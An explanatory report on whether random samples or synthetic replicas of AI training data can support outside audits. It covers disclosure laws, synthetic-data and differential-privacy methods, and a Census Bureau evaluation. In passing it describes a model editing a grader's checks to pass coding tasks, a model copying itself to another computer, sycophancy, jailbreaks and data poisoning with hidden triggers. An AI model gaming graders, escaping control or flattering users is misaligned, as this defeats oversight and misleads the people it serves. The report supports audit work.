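# Whether Synthetic or Sampled Training Data Can Support Audits of AI Models

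## What do auditors want from training data, and what are they given?

An AI model such as a chatbot learns from its training corpus, which is all the data that a developer trains it on, from web pages to exercises that the model attempts and a program grades. Outside auditors, who check models on behalf of regulators, customers or the public, have good reasons to inspect the corpus. A model can pick up dangerous knowledge and social biases from it, and a model that has already seen the questions on a safety test can pass without being safe. But developers seldom open the corpus to outsiders. They may instead offer a random sample of real records, each drawn with a known probability of selection. Or they may offer a synthetic replica, an artificial dataset generated by a model fitted to the real data, which should share the real data's statistical properties. Whether either substitute can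 support an audit depends on what the auditor wants to find out and which part of the corpus contains the relevant evidence.

### The stages of training

Developers train large language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Pretraining text makes up most of the training corpus by volume. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes it as a mixture of public data, partners' data, synthetic data and text by human writers.

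Fine-tuning uses far less data, consisting of prompts paired with good answers that the model learns to imitate. Developers also collect preference data, in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They can use many such choices to train a second model to score answers, or to adjust the chatbot directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a broken program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

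Reinforcement learning data differs from other training data because the developer supplies only the tasks and the grader, and the model writes the attempts it learns from. An auditor who receives the tasks without the grader could miss what the model learns from them. For example, if the model can earn full marks on a coding exercise by editing the grader's checks, the exercise can teach it to do that instead of writing a correct program. Data from the later training stages is also easy to miss because there is little of it. If a corpus holds ten billion pretraining documents and one million preference comparisons, a uniform random sample of 10,000 records would contain about one comparison.

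Synthetic data can be part of a training corpus or a substitute for it. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on synthetic data from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. An auditor may want to inspect that data like any other part of the corpus. A synthetic replica is a substitute that the developer makes for outsiders.

### What an audit is, and what an auditor may see

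*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual vocabulary for auditors' access. It defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation that identifies risks and improves transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet set criteria. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, the developer's internal test results and the training data.

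Under this scheme, an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still be unable to evaluate its training data, because the weights do not include the corpus. According to Casper and colleagues, as of January 2024 the publicly known outside audits of leading systems had relied on black-box access and limited documents such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model.

"Access to training data" can itself mean several things:

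- The full corpus. The developer publishes the data, admits the auditor to it, or releases the code that rebuilds it. Google first released C4, a large collection of web text, in the form of a script, as Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* recounts. Rebuilding such a dataset takes computing power that many interested people lack.
- A random sample. Much depends on the sampling fraction, the share of the corpus that the sample contains.
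- A synthetic replica.
- Summary statistics, such as counts, proportions and lists of sources.
- Queries that the developer runs. The auditor writes a question or a program, the developer runs it on the real data, and the auditor receives only the result.

These forms can be combined. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop tests on mock versions of a model and its data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. The mock data only has to be good enough to write working code against, which is a much lower standard than answering the auditor's question.

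### Four questions

Auditors' questions about a corpus fall into four kinds, and a dataset that answers one kind may be useless for another.

*Prevalence* is how common something is. An auditor worried about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might ask in what share of preference comparisons the raters chose the flattering answer over the accurate one. An error of a percentage point or two will rarely change the auditor's conclusion.

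*Presence* is whether a particular item is in the training data. For example, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) might measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If the developer trained the model on those questions, a high score is weak evidence of how it will treat other requests. The presence of a benchmark's questions, or close equivalents, in training data is called contamination. When auditors check for presence, an item's share of the corpus hardly matters, because a few hundred records among billions may be the whole problem.

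Auditors also want to establish *cause*, or whether the data produced a behaviour. Suppose a model under test tries to copy itself to another computer. It might have learned to do this from stories about rogue machines in the pretraining text, or because a grader in reinforcement learning rewarded something similar. Finding such stories in the corpus would not show that they caused the behaviour, because the model might have behaved the same way without them. The auditor needs to know what the model would have done if the data had been different.

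An auditor checking for *absence* wants to know whether the corpus is entirely free of something. A developer may claim to have removed every protocol for growing dangerous viruses, or a regulator may want assurance that nobody planted poisoned documents, which can make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Casper and colleagues consider access to data especially important for investigating poisoning when a model learns from internet text. A single bad record disproves a claim of absence, but confirming the claim requires searching the whole corpus with a method that can recognise the relevant material. Recognition is easier when checking for presence, because the auditor starts with a known item, whereas a claim of absence usually covers a class of items that nobody can list in advance.

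All four questions concern the data that a developer trained a model on, not the data that an auditor tests it with. The two are easy to confuse because synthetic data can replace either. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. An auditor without real applicants' records might feed such a tool invented applicants and compare how it scores men and women. This test can reveal how the tool treats those applicants, but it gives no direct view of the records that the vendor trained the tool on. Some studies of synthetic data in audits replace only the test data, so their successes do not show that a replica of a training corpus would work.

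### Does the data determine the behaviour?

One argument for focusing audits on the finished system rather than the corpus is that two developers could train different models on identical records. They might repeat some records more often, use them in a different order, build the network differently or reward different behavior. A company can also add filters and standing instructions after training, which change what users see without altering the training records.

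Pretraining on internet text can teach a model how to carry out illegal activities, and developers then try to remove the ability through fine-tuning. An auditor who read only the pretraining text would wrongly predict that the released product gives criminal advice. But as Casper and colleagues point out, the ability can resurface through jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or after someone fine-tunes the model on a small number of new examples. Testing only the released product might miss this, whereas an auditor who also knew the corpus would know which dormant abilities to look for.

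The best case for giving auditors access to training data is fairly modest. Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box information helps auditors design tests, offers clues about possible problems, and helps trace problems to a source. For instance, if a developer collected human judgements from an unrepresentative group, an auditor can guess which social biases to test for. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, made a stronger claim in 2023, calling AI systems "first and foremost a representation of their training datasets". That goes too far for a model that also learned from graded attempts of its own. But the corpus is worth examining even if it only narrows the list of hypotheses to test. Imperfect substitutes for the data could also serve this purpose, because auditors would test the clues they found.

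### Why developers withhold the corpus

Privacy is one reason developers may withhold training data from auditors. Web text contains personal information, and some companies train on their customers' conversations. OpenAI reports that it used interactions from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to train GPT-6 Astra, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It also reports filtering the data to reduce personal information.

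Copyright is another reason developers disclose little about their training data. A Hugging Face memo suggests that developers fear legal exposure where it is unclear whether using the data is lawful. It notes that after a copyright lawsuit raised Meta's use of the books3 dataset for the first Llama model, Meta described the data for Llama 2 in a single paragraph, plus a page of safety and bias analysis. The memo also describes a wider decline in disclosure. Google's C4 dataset was fully reproducible in 2019, but the company included only one sentence about training data when it announced PaLM 2 in 2023.

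Developers also regard the composition of the corpus as a trade secret. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court that California's disclosure law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Security is another reason for their reluctance. Casper and colleagues accept that deeper audits raise the risk of leaks, which could expose trade secrets or enable misuse, but they argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards could bring the added risk close to that of common existing practices. A leaked corpus might also help an attacker work out where to plant poisoned text.

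A random sample consists of real records, so it has the same privacy and copyright problems as the full corpus, on a smaller scale. A synthetic replica may ease those problems. Neither does much to protect trade secrets, because a sample or replica that preserves the corpus's proportions well enough to answer questions about prevalence also reveals its mix of data to competitors.

### What the law requires

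In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains the template, which came out in July 2025. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining through fine-tuning and alignment. It must list large public datasets and describe the provider's other sources, including user data and synthetic data. It must also list the scraped web domains in the top 10 per cent by volume of content scraped, with a lighter rule for small companies.

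The template's omissions matter more to an auditor than its contents. For each medium, providers report only which of three size ranges their data falls into, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold spread. The European Commission expressly lets them withhold the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets, and does not ask them to list individual works. An auditor therefore cannot use the official summary to estimate how common a type of content is or to check whether a particular item is in the data. A faithful random sample would reveal the source mix that the Commission allows companies to keep secret.

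The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date, and providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

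Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (general ranges are enough), whether the datasets contain personal information, and any cleaning or processing. Like Europe's rules, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

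The California duty is in force but under challenge. xAI sued on constitutional grounds, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for the company while the case continues. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, though not a likelihood, and left open that further evidence might show such summaries to be of limited use to consumers. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

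### What outsiders received in 2025 and 2026

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act had recently begun to require. By January 2026 they had found no summaries from the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They had only five documents to assess, and one of these, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not presented as a summary under the Act. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* plausibly suggested that companies were buying time until enforcement. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is consistent with that explanation, since it is dated 30 July 2026, three days before fines became possible.

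Publication then picked up quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the January search, counted 39 summaries in early August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that in the lab's preliminary view lacked a mandatory summary. The grades for the leading developers are poor. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while that of the Swiss public model Apertus gets A and A+.

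The researchers chose and weighted the 242 checks behind those grades with a view to helping people such as copyright holders, who want to know whether a company took their work. A provider can score well while revealing little that a safety auditor could use. The image company Bria earned high marks in the January assessment partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

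The GPT-6 Astra summary is an example of what outsiders now get. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It does not say which of the archive's dated versions it used, so readers cannot work out which pages were included. The template calls for domain names, but OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources". In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. An auditor can learn from documents like these that the corpus includes a broad category of data, such as customers' conversations, but cannot learn how much of it there is or check for a particular record.

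Litigants have gained little from the summaries either. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its users' comments to train Claude, but the AI Accountability Lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the domains the company scraped. None of the summaries the lab had read by August mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, but an auditor without a legal claim cannot. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a given domain.

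The regulator has more leverage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the summary rule, however, the Commission's notice limits the AI Office to judging whether the provider filled in the template correctly, so even the regulator will not check whether specific content went into a model.

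## How is a synthetic replica made, and what does it keep?

Statistical agencies faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Researchers wanted individual records from surveys and tax files, but the law forbade agencies to reveal facts about the people in them. Agencies therefore developed methods for releasing useful data without revealing those facts, known as disclosure control. Older methods alter real records, for example by swapping values between households or adding random noise. Synthetic data goes further by replacing real values with simulated ones. A developer could replicate a training corpus in much the same way, with similar limits.

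### Replacing every value, or only some

Two statisticians proposed synthetic data in the same journal issue in 1993, as Reiter recounts in *Synthetic Data*. Under Donald Rubin's proposal, an agency draws a new random sample of people from its list of the population. It does not know how these people would have answered the survey, so it simulates their answers with a statistical model fitted to the real ones. It repeats the process and publishes several such datasets, none of which contains a real answer.

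Roderick Little suggested keeping the real survey respondents and replacing only some of their values, such as those that are sensitive or could identify someone. The US Federal Reserve does this in its Survey of Consumer Finances, where it simulates only the monetary values that carry a high risk of disclosure. This approach depends less on the quality of the model because much of the data is still real. The equivalent for a training corpus would be real documents with invented names and account numbers, which might address privacy concerns but would do little about copyright.

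### One variable at a time

The US Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database contains payroll and employee counts since 1975 for every US business establishment with paid staff. The records come from tax files, so the bureau is not allowed to publish any real value, or even reveal that a particular business filed a return. According to Reiter, disguising the largest businesses would have taken so much noise that the data would have been of limited use. The bureau released a synthetic version instead.

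Its statisticians worked through the variables in sequence. They began with a model of the first variable, x₁, and drew simulated values from it. Next they fitted a model that predicts x₂ from x₁ in the real data, applied it to the simulated x₁ values, and drew x₂ values at random around the predictions. The third variable then depends on the first two, and so on:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ) = f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₚ | x₁, …, xₚ₋₁)

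Here f(x₂ | x₁) means the distribution of x₂ among records with a given value of x₁. The equation is exact for any dataset, so errors come from the models used to estimate each term. For instance, a straight-line regression cannot reproduce a curved relationship. Later projects have often used decision trees instead of regressions, and some use neural networks that generate all the variables at once.

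Whatever the method, a replica will lack any relationship that its generator leaves out. Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference comparisons, each between a flattering answer and an accurate one. In half of them, the user's prompt states an opinion. The developer matches the share of prompts with an opinion and the share of raters who chose flattery, but simulates the two separately, with no link between them. The table shows the number of times raters chose the flattering answer, with the replica's expected averages rounded.

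| Prompts | Real data | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| User stated an opinion (500) | 400 | 250 |
| User stated no opinion (500) | 100 | 250 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 500 |

The replica preserves the prevalence of flattery, since raters chose it half the time in both datasets. But in the real data they chose it 80 per cent of the time when the user had stated an opinion and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, a correlation of 0.6. In the replica the correlation is zero. An auditor using the replica would wrongly conclude that raters do not reward a model for agreeing with users.

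A developer can test for such losses. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2017), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, mix real and synthetic records and fit a model to tell them apart. The more accurately the model separates them, the worse the replica is. The researchers tried this on simulated data with ten variables, using a deliberately bad generator that set every correlation to zero. The test detected this flaw more clearly when the real correlations were stronger.

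However, the test can only find differences that its model can represent. In the flattery example, a model that includes only the separate variables would detect no difference, because the totals match. A model that also includes combinations of variables would give a score about 130 times the one expected by chance from a correct replica. Only someone with the real data can run the test, so the auditor would have to trust the developer's choice of model.

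Modelling every pair of variables would fix this example, but the generator could still miss patterns that involve three variables, as it might if raters rewarded agreement only on medical questions. A developer also cannot keep adding relationships indefinitely. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) points out that a release that accurately supported arbitrarily many analyses would allow someone to reconstruct the confidential data.

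### Why one replica understates the uncertainty

Even a replica from a correct model contains random error, because its records are random draws. If the agency releases several datasets, users can measure that error. They calculate the same estimate in each of m datasets and take the average. They also need two measures of spread: v, the average of the variances that ordinary software reports for the estimates, and b, the variance of the estimates from one dataset to the next. For fully synthetic data, *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) gives Rubin's rule for the variance of the averaged estimate:

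T = (1 + 1/m) b − v

For partially synthetic data, Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, derived a different rule:

T = v + b/m

Rubin's method draws new people for every dataset, so b includes the sampling error of those extra draws, and his rule subtracts it. Little's method keeps the same people throughout, so their sampling error does not show up in b and the rule has to add it. When Reiter applied the fully synthetic rule to partially synthetic data in 5,000 simulations, it produced a negative variance every time.

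Suppose an auditor receives five fully synthetic datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, and raters chose the flattering answer in 47, 49, 50, 51 and 53 per cent of them. Then b is 5 and v is about 2.5, in squared percentage points. Rubin's rule gives a variance of 3.5, or a standard error of about 1.9 points. (With so few datasets this figure is itself rough, and a proper confidence interval would allow for that.)

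An auditor with only one of the five datasets could not calculate b. Software would treat the simulated records as real ones and report a standard error of 1.6 points, the square root of 2.5. But if b is 5, the variance of an estimate from a single dataset is 7.5 under Rubin's rule, so the standard error is 2.7 points. The software counts only the error from drawing the simulated records, and leaves out the sampling error in the original data and the uncertainty in the model fitted to it.

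This matters less if the auditor wants to know about the corpus itself rather than a wider population it represents. Snoke and colleagues argue that one synthetic dataset can be enough for approximating the result the real data would give, provided the synthesis model is correct.

If the model is wrong, more replicas will not correct the error. The combining rules assume that synthesis does not bias the analysis, as *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) notes. If a hundred replicas of the flattery data were made by simulating the two variables separately, they would all show a correlation near zero, and the rules would produce a narrow confidence interval around that wrong value.

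### Differential privacy

Simulated records can still expose real people. Reiter imagines a dataset with four variables, each coded 0 or 1, in which only one person has 0 for all four. If the generator copies the real frequency of each combination, a simulated record with four zeros reveals that such a person was in the real data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private, since powerful generators can memorise and repeat their training examples.

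Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Let M be a process with some randomness in it, such as one that turns a real dataset into a replica. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. The parameter epsilon (ε) sets this factor, and smaller values mean more privacy. The maximum factor is about 1.11 for an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 for an epsilon of 1, and 22,000 for an epsilon of 10. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit.

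Ponomareva and colleagues call epsilon values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. The formal guarantee is very loose near ten, and they recommend running realistic attacks on the replica to see what leaks.

An epsilon means little unless the developer explains what counts as one record. A record could be a single document or everything one person wrote. If the guarantee covers single documents and someone contributed ten, the epsilon that applies to that person is up to ten times larger.

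A private replica appeals to auditors mainly because the privacy loss occurs only once, when the replica is made. Anyone can then run any number of analyses on it without weakening the guarantee. But the limit on what the replica can reveal about one record also prevents an auditor from learning much about whether a particular text was in the corpus.

Data holders usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise. To publish a count with an epsilon of 1, they can add a random number with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This hardly affects a count of 400, but a count of 1 could easily come out as 0 or 3.

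### Building a dataset from small tables

Adding noise to the count for every possible combination of values would ruin most datasets. Twenty variables with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, nearly all of them empty, and the noise added to the empty ones would swamp the real records. In *Privbayes* (2014), Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues proposed measuring only small tables, each covering a few variables. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes this method as a compromise between ignoring most combinations and trying to measure them all.

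*Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks* (Bao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) explains a later version of PrivBayes step by step, using a dataset of people's age, schooling and income. PrivBayes first scores each pair of variables by how far it departs from independence, and adds noise to the scores. It then links the variables with the strongest scores, while limiting the size of the tables. In the example, it links schooling to age and income to schooling.

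Next, the method counts how many people fall into each cell of the small tables, adds noise to the counts, changes negative counts to zero and rescales the results into probabilities. Finally it simulates people one at a time. It draws an age, then a level of schooling from the distribution for that age, then an income from the distribution for that level of schooling:

P(age) · P(schooling | age) · P(income | schooling)

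The replica loses rare values and any link between age and income that schooling does not explain. In an illustration by Bao and colleagues, noise changes the number of people aged 95 to 99 from one to zero, so nobody of that age can appear in the replica. In the replica, 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds with the same schooling also have the same chance of a high income, even if their chances differ in the real data.

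Many practical methods for private tables select some statistics, measure them with noise and estimate a full dataset from the results. Ponomareva and colleagues stress that the synthetic dataset is not guaranteed to keep information that the method did not measure directly. With some newer methods, such as AIM, users can specify in advance which statistics matter to them, and the method uses most of the privacy budget on those.

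Snoke and colleagues warn that a replica built around an analyst's intended model may falsely reassure the analyst that the model is correct, because the replica lacks the patterns that would have contradicted the model. An auditor could use such a replica to answer a prepared list of questions quite well, but it could still be a poor place to look for problems that nobody had thought of.

### A limit from cryptography

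*PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data* (Ullman and Vadhan, 2020) proves that no efficient differentially private algorithm can preserve even simple correlations for every database. The proof concerns databases in which every column contains only yes-or-no values. For each pair of columns, the replica must have roughly the right share of rows with each pair of values. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the database's size. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

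The proof starts from a database of messages with digital signatures, encoded so that simple statistics show whether the signatures are valid. A replica that preserves these statistics must contain messages with valid signatures. Either the generator copied one from the real data, which violates privacy, or it forged one, which is infeasible if the cryptography is sound.

The theorem is about the worst case, and real preference data doesn't look like an encoded list of signatures. On real tables, private methods can work well enough to be useful. Ullman and Vadhan draw a contrast that matters more to auditors, which is that publishing all the pairwise statistics privately is easy, but producing a set of rows that matches them all at once is hard. The statistics can be published by adding noise to each one. A database with 1,000 columns has about four million of them, which a computer can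 handle, and the noise will be small if the database has enough rows. An auditor who only needs to know about pairs of variables may therefore do better to ask for the noisy statistics instead of the replica.

### Replicas of text

Most of a training corpus is text, which has no columns to tabulate. The generator is usually a language model already trained on public data, and the developer has to make its output resemble the private documents without revealing any of them.

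Ponomareva and colleagues report that private fine-tuning gives the best results when there is enough data and computing power. In ordinary fine-tuning, each document produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's weights that would make the document more probable. Private fine-tuning shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set size, to limit each document's influence. It then combines the gradients from a random batch of documents, adds noise, and adjusts the weights. After many rounds, the developer can use the model to generate as many synthetic documents as it likes.

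Private fine-tuning typically requires a dataset with at least tens of thousands of separate units to protect. Web data should have enough if each page is a unit. But if the developer wants to protect each person who compared answers, a preference dataset from a few hundred raters would be too small, even if every rater made thousands of comparisons.

Other methods do not change the model's weights. In private inference, the developer puts the private documents into the model's prompts and protects them as the model generates text. For instance, many copies of the model can each predict the next token from a different document. The developer's software combines these predictions so that no single document has much influence, chooses a token, and repeats the process.

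Private Evolution needs even less access to the model. A public model writes a batch of candidate documents, and the developer's software matches each private document to the candidate it most resembles. The software counts the matches, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts. The public model then writes variations on those, and the process repeats.

All of these methods favour what many documents share. Suppose the noise in Private Evolution has a standard deviation of 20 matches. Five thousand conversations about tax returns would stand out, so the replica would probably contain tax-return conversations in roughly the right style. A single document explaining how to make a nerve agent would add one match to some candidate's total, and nobody could tell it from noise. Exact wording is even more likely to be lost. A test question that appears in one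 document is unlikely to reappear word for word unless the public model could have produced it anyway.

A generator that writes each document independently also loses the connections between documents. Its output would not show that one user came back to the same delusion every night for a month, or that the corpus contained 400 copies of the same page.

Reinforcement learning exercises may be the hardest part of the corpus to imitate usefully. Whether a model can cheat on a coding task may depend on one careless line in the grader, and a generator could write thousands of plausible graders in the same general style without reproducing any of the original mistakes.

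If developers offer evidence that a text replica is good, auditors should ask which uses that evidence supports. Ponomareva and colleagues describe private synthetic text as a very young field and argue that generic claims of high quality are not enough. Synthetic data can closely resemble the original but be poor material for training another model, or resemble it less closely and be good material. It can also reproduce general trends but give wrong answers in statistical tests. If a chatbot trained on the replica performs well, that shows the replica is useful for training chatbots, but it is weak evidence that an auditor could find a problem in the replica.

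A text replica can also contain things that were never in the corpus. The generator learned to write from public data, so a benchmark question in its output may have come from that data instead of the corpus. And if the generator has had safety training, it may avoid writing the abusive or dangerous material that the auditor is looking for, which would make the replica look cleaner than the corpus.

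## Which statistical results survive synthesis?

Researchers can test a replica by running the same analysis on it and on the real records and comparing the results. They have mostly done this with tables about people and businesses. In those tests, simple summaries such as medians and counts usually survived synthesis. Relationships between variables often weakened or disappeared, and results about small groups were unreliable. How good a replica looks also depends on how researchers define agreement.

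### Measures of agreement

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much more often raters choose the flattering answer when the user has stated an opinion. In the real preference data the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 14. In a replica it is 15 points, with an interval of 9 to 21. The auditor could compare these results in several ways:

- *Relative error* is the gap between the two estimates divided by the real one. Here it is 5/10, or 50 per cent.
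- *Same sign* means that both estimates point in the same direction. These do, because both are positive.
- *Same statistical conclusion* means that a researcher would draw the same inference from both. Neither interval includes zero, so the researcher would call the difference statistically significant either way.
- *Confidence interval overlap* measures how much of their range the two intervals share.

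To calculate the overlap, call the lower and upper ends of the real interval l₁ and u₁, and those of the synthetic interval l₂ and u₂. The length they share is

s = min(u₁, u₂) − max(l₁, l₂)

and the overlap is the average of the shares that this makes up of each interval:

overlap = ½ · [ s / (u₁ − l₁) + s / (u₂ − l₂) ]

In the example, the intervals share the range from 9 to 14, so s is 5. This is 5/8 of the real interval and 5/12 of the synthetic one, and the average of these fractions gives an overlap of 0.52. Identical intervals score 1, while intervals that do not touch get a negative score, which researchers often count as zero.

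A replica can do well on one measure and badly on another. A synthetic interval from −40 to 60 would be useless to the auditor, but the overlap would rise slightly to 0.54 because that interval would cover the whole real one. If both datasets had a hundred times as many records and gave the same estimates, each interval would be a tenth as wide and the overlap would fall to zero, although the relative error would still be 50 per cent.

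*An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* distinguishes decision agreement, in which the real and synthetic estimates have the same direction and significance, from estimate agreement, in which the synthetic estimate falls inside the real interval. The flattery replica achieves only decision agreement, because its estimate of 15 is outside the real interval of 6 to 14. Perfect decision agreement is too much to expect. Analyses in that study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so the researchers expected decisions to agree about 80 per cent of the time.

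### A synthetic file of Americans' earnings

*A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) compares a synthetic dataset with the confidential file behind it. Stanley and Totty work for the US Census Bureau, which produced the data. The confidential file links responses from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) to tax and Social Security records for about 783,000 people. The public version, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, consists of four replicas in which the bureau simulated every value, one variable at a time, mainly with regressions. Users can develop an analysis on the replicas and then ask the bureau to run it on the confidential file.

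Stanley and Totty calculated more than 500 statistics on both the confidential and the synthetic data, covering topics from the gender pay gap to retirement. The median relative error was 8 per cent for descriptive statistics, such as averages and counts, and 24 per cent for regression results. In a later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, they trace much of that gap to one analysis of how disability benefits affect work. Without it, the regression figure falls to 12 per cent. In the confidential data, people's chance of having earnings dropped steeply once a disability began, but in the synthetic data it declined gradually.

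They could compare statistical conclusions for 94 regression coefficients:

| Result | Coefficients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion from both versions | 59 | 63% |
| Significant only in the confidential data | 31 | 33% |
| Significant only in the synthetic data | 2 | 2% |
| Significant in both, with opposite signs | 2 | 2% |

The synthetic and real coefficients had the same sign in 79 per cent of cases. The synthetic intervals were nearly twice as wide as the real ones on average, partly because the formula for combining the four replicas allows for the uncertainty that synthesis adds. Even so, 48 per cent of them did not overlap the corresponding real interval, which Stanley and Totty take as a sign of bias in the synthesis.

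Of the 35 conclusions that differed, 31 involved a relationship that was significant in the confidential data but not in the synthetic data. Synthesis tends to add noise and weaken the links between variables, so estimates move towards zero and their intervals widen. Some estimates moved away from zero instead. The earnings premium for an advanced degree over leaving high school without a diploma was 328 per cent in the confidential data and 453 per cent in the synthetic data.

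Stanley and Totty find it reassuring that false and reversed findings were so rare. This is some reason to take a pattern in a replica more seriously than the absence of one. But they mostly tested well-known relationships that they expected to find, so there were few chances for the synthetic data to show a relationship where none existed. An auditor who tried hundreds of speculative comparisons would have many more chances of finding a false relationship.

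### Why some results survived

Medians were almost identical in the original and synthetic data, but the synthetic means were often too high. This is probably because a synthesiser has to disguise extreme values, which affect a mean far more than a median. For example, if five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and synthesis changes the highest salary to $260,000, the mean doubles from $40,000 to $80,000 but the median stays at $40,000.

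Analyses that added outside data did especially badly. To study the minimum wage, Stanley and Totty added each state's legal minimum for each year to the records. A higher minimum raised teenagers' pay in the confidential data but had no detectable effect in the synthetic data. The bureau had not given its synthesiser the minimum wage figures, so the relationship could survive only if the synthesiser happened to reproduce how teenagers' pay varied by state and year. Across all the analyses of this kind, the synthetic results were almost unrelated to the real ones.

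Analyses that followed the same people over time also tended to fail. The bureau had modelled the level of each person's earnings in each year rather than the change from one year to the next. This can give a realistic spread of earnings in every year while making individual careers too erratic. The median person's earnings varied 42 per cent more over time in the synthetic data than in the confidential data. Stanley and Totty also estimated the value of an extra year of schooling in two ways. Comparing different people gave 9.2 per cent in the confidential data and 7.0 per cent in the synthetic data. Using changes in the same people's earnings gave 7.7 and 4.2 per cent.

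Other results were lost because the synthesiser left out links between variables. Americans born later in the year have tended to complete slightly more schooling, because of rules on when children start school and may leave. Economists use this pattern to estimate the effect of schooling on pay. It was lost from the synthetic data because the bureau's model of education did not include date of birth.

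Sharp thresholds can disappear too. The economists Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan suspected that the number of couples drops abruptly at the point where the wife starts to earn more than the husband. They did not see the drop in the synthetic data, but the bureau found it when it ran their analysis on the confidential file.

These patterns do not always predict which results will survive. During the Vietnam War, the US government used a lottery based on birth dates to decide which young men it could draft. Stanley and Totty compared men's earnings before and after the lottery, the kind of within-person analysis that usually failed. Eligibility for the draft reduced later earnings by 11.4 per cent in the confidential data and 11.7 per cent in the synthetic data. An auditor with only the synthetic data could not have known that this result was accurate and the minimum wage result was not.

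Stanley and Totty stress that the bureau chose the synthesiser's regression method in 2003, and that synthesisers based on decision trees are now easier to use and can be more accurate. A decision tree splits records into ever more similar groups, so it can pick up curved relationships and combinations of variables that a simple regression misses. Stanley and Totty therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the accuracy of future synthetic data. They also note that the confidential file contains errors, so a difference between the two files does not always make the synthetic data less accurate.

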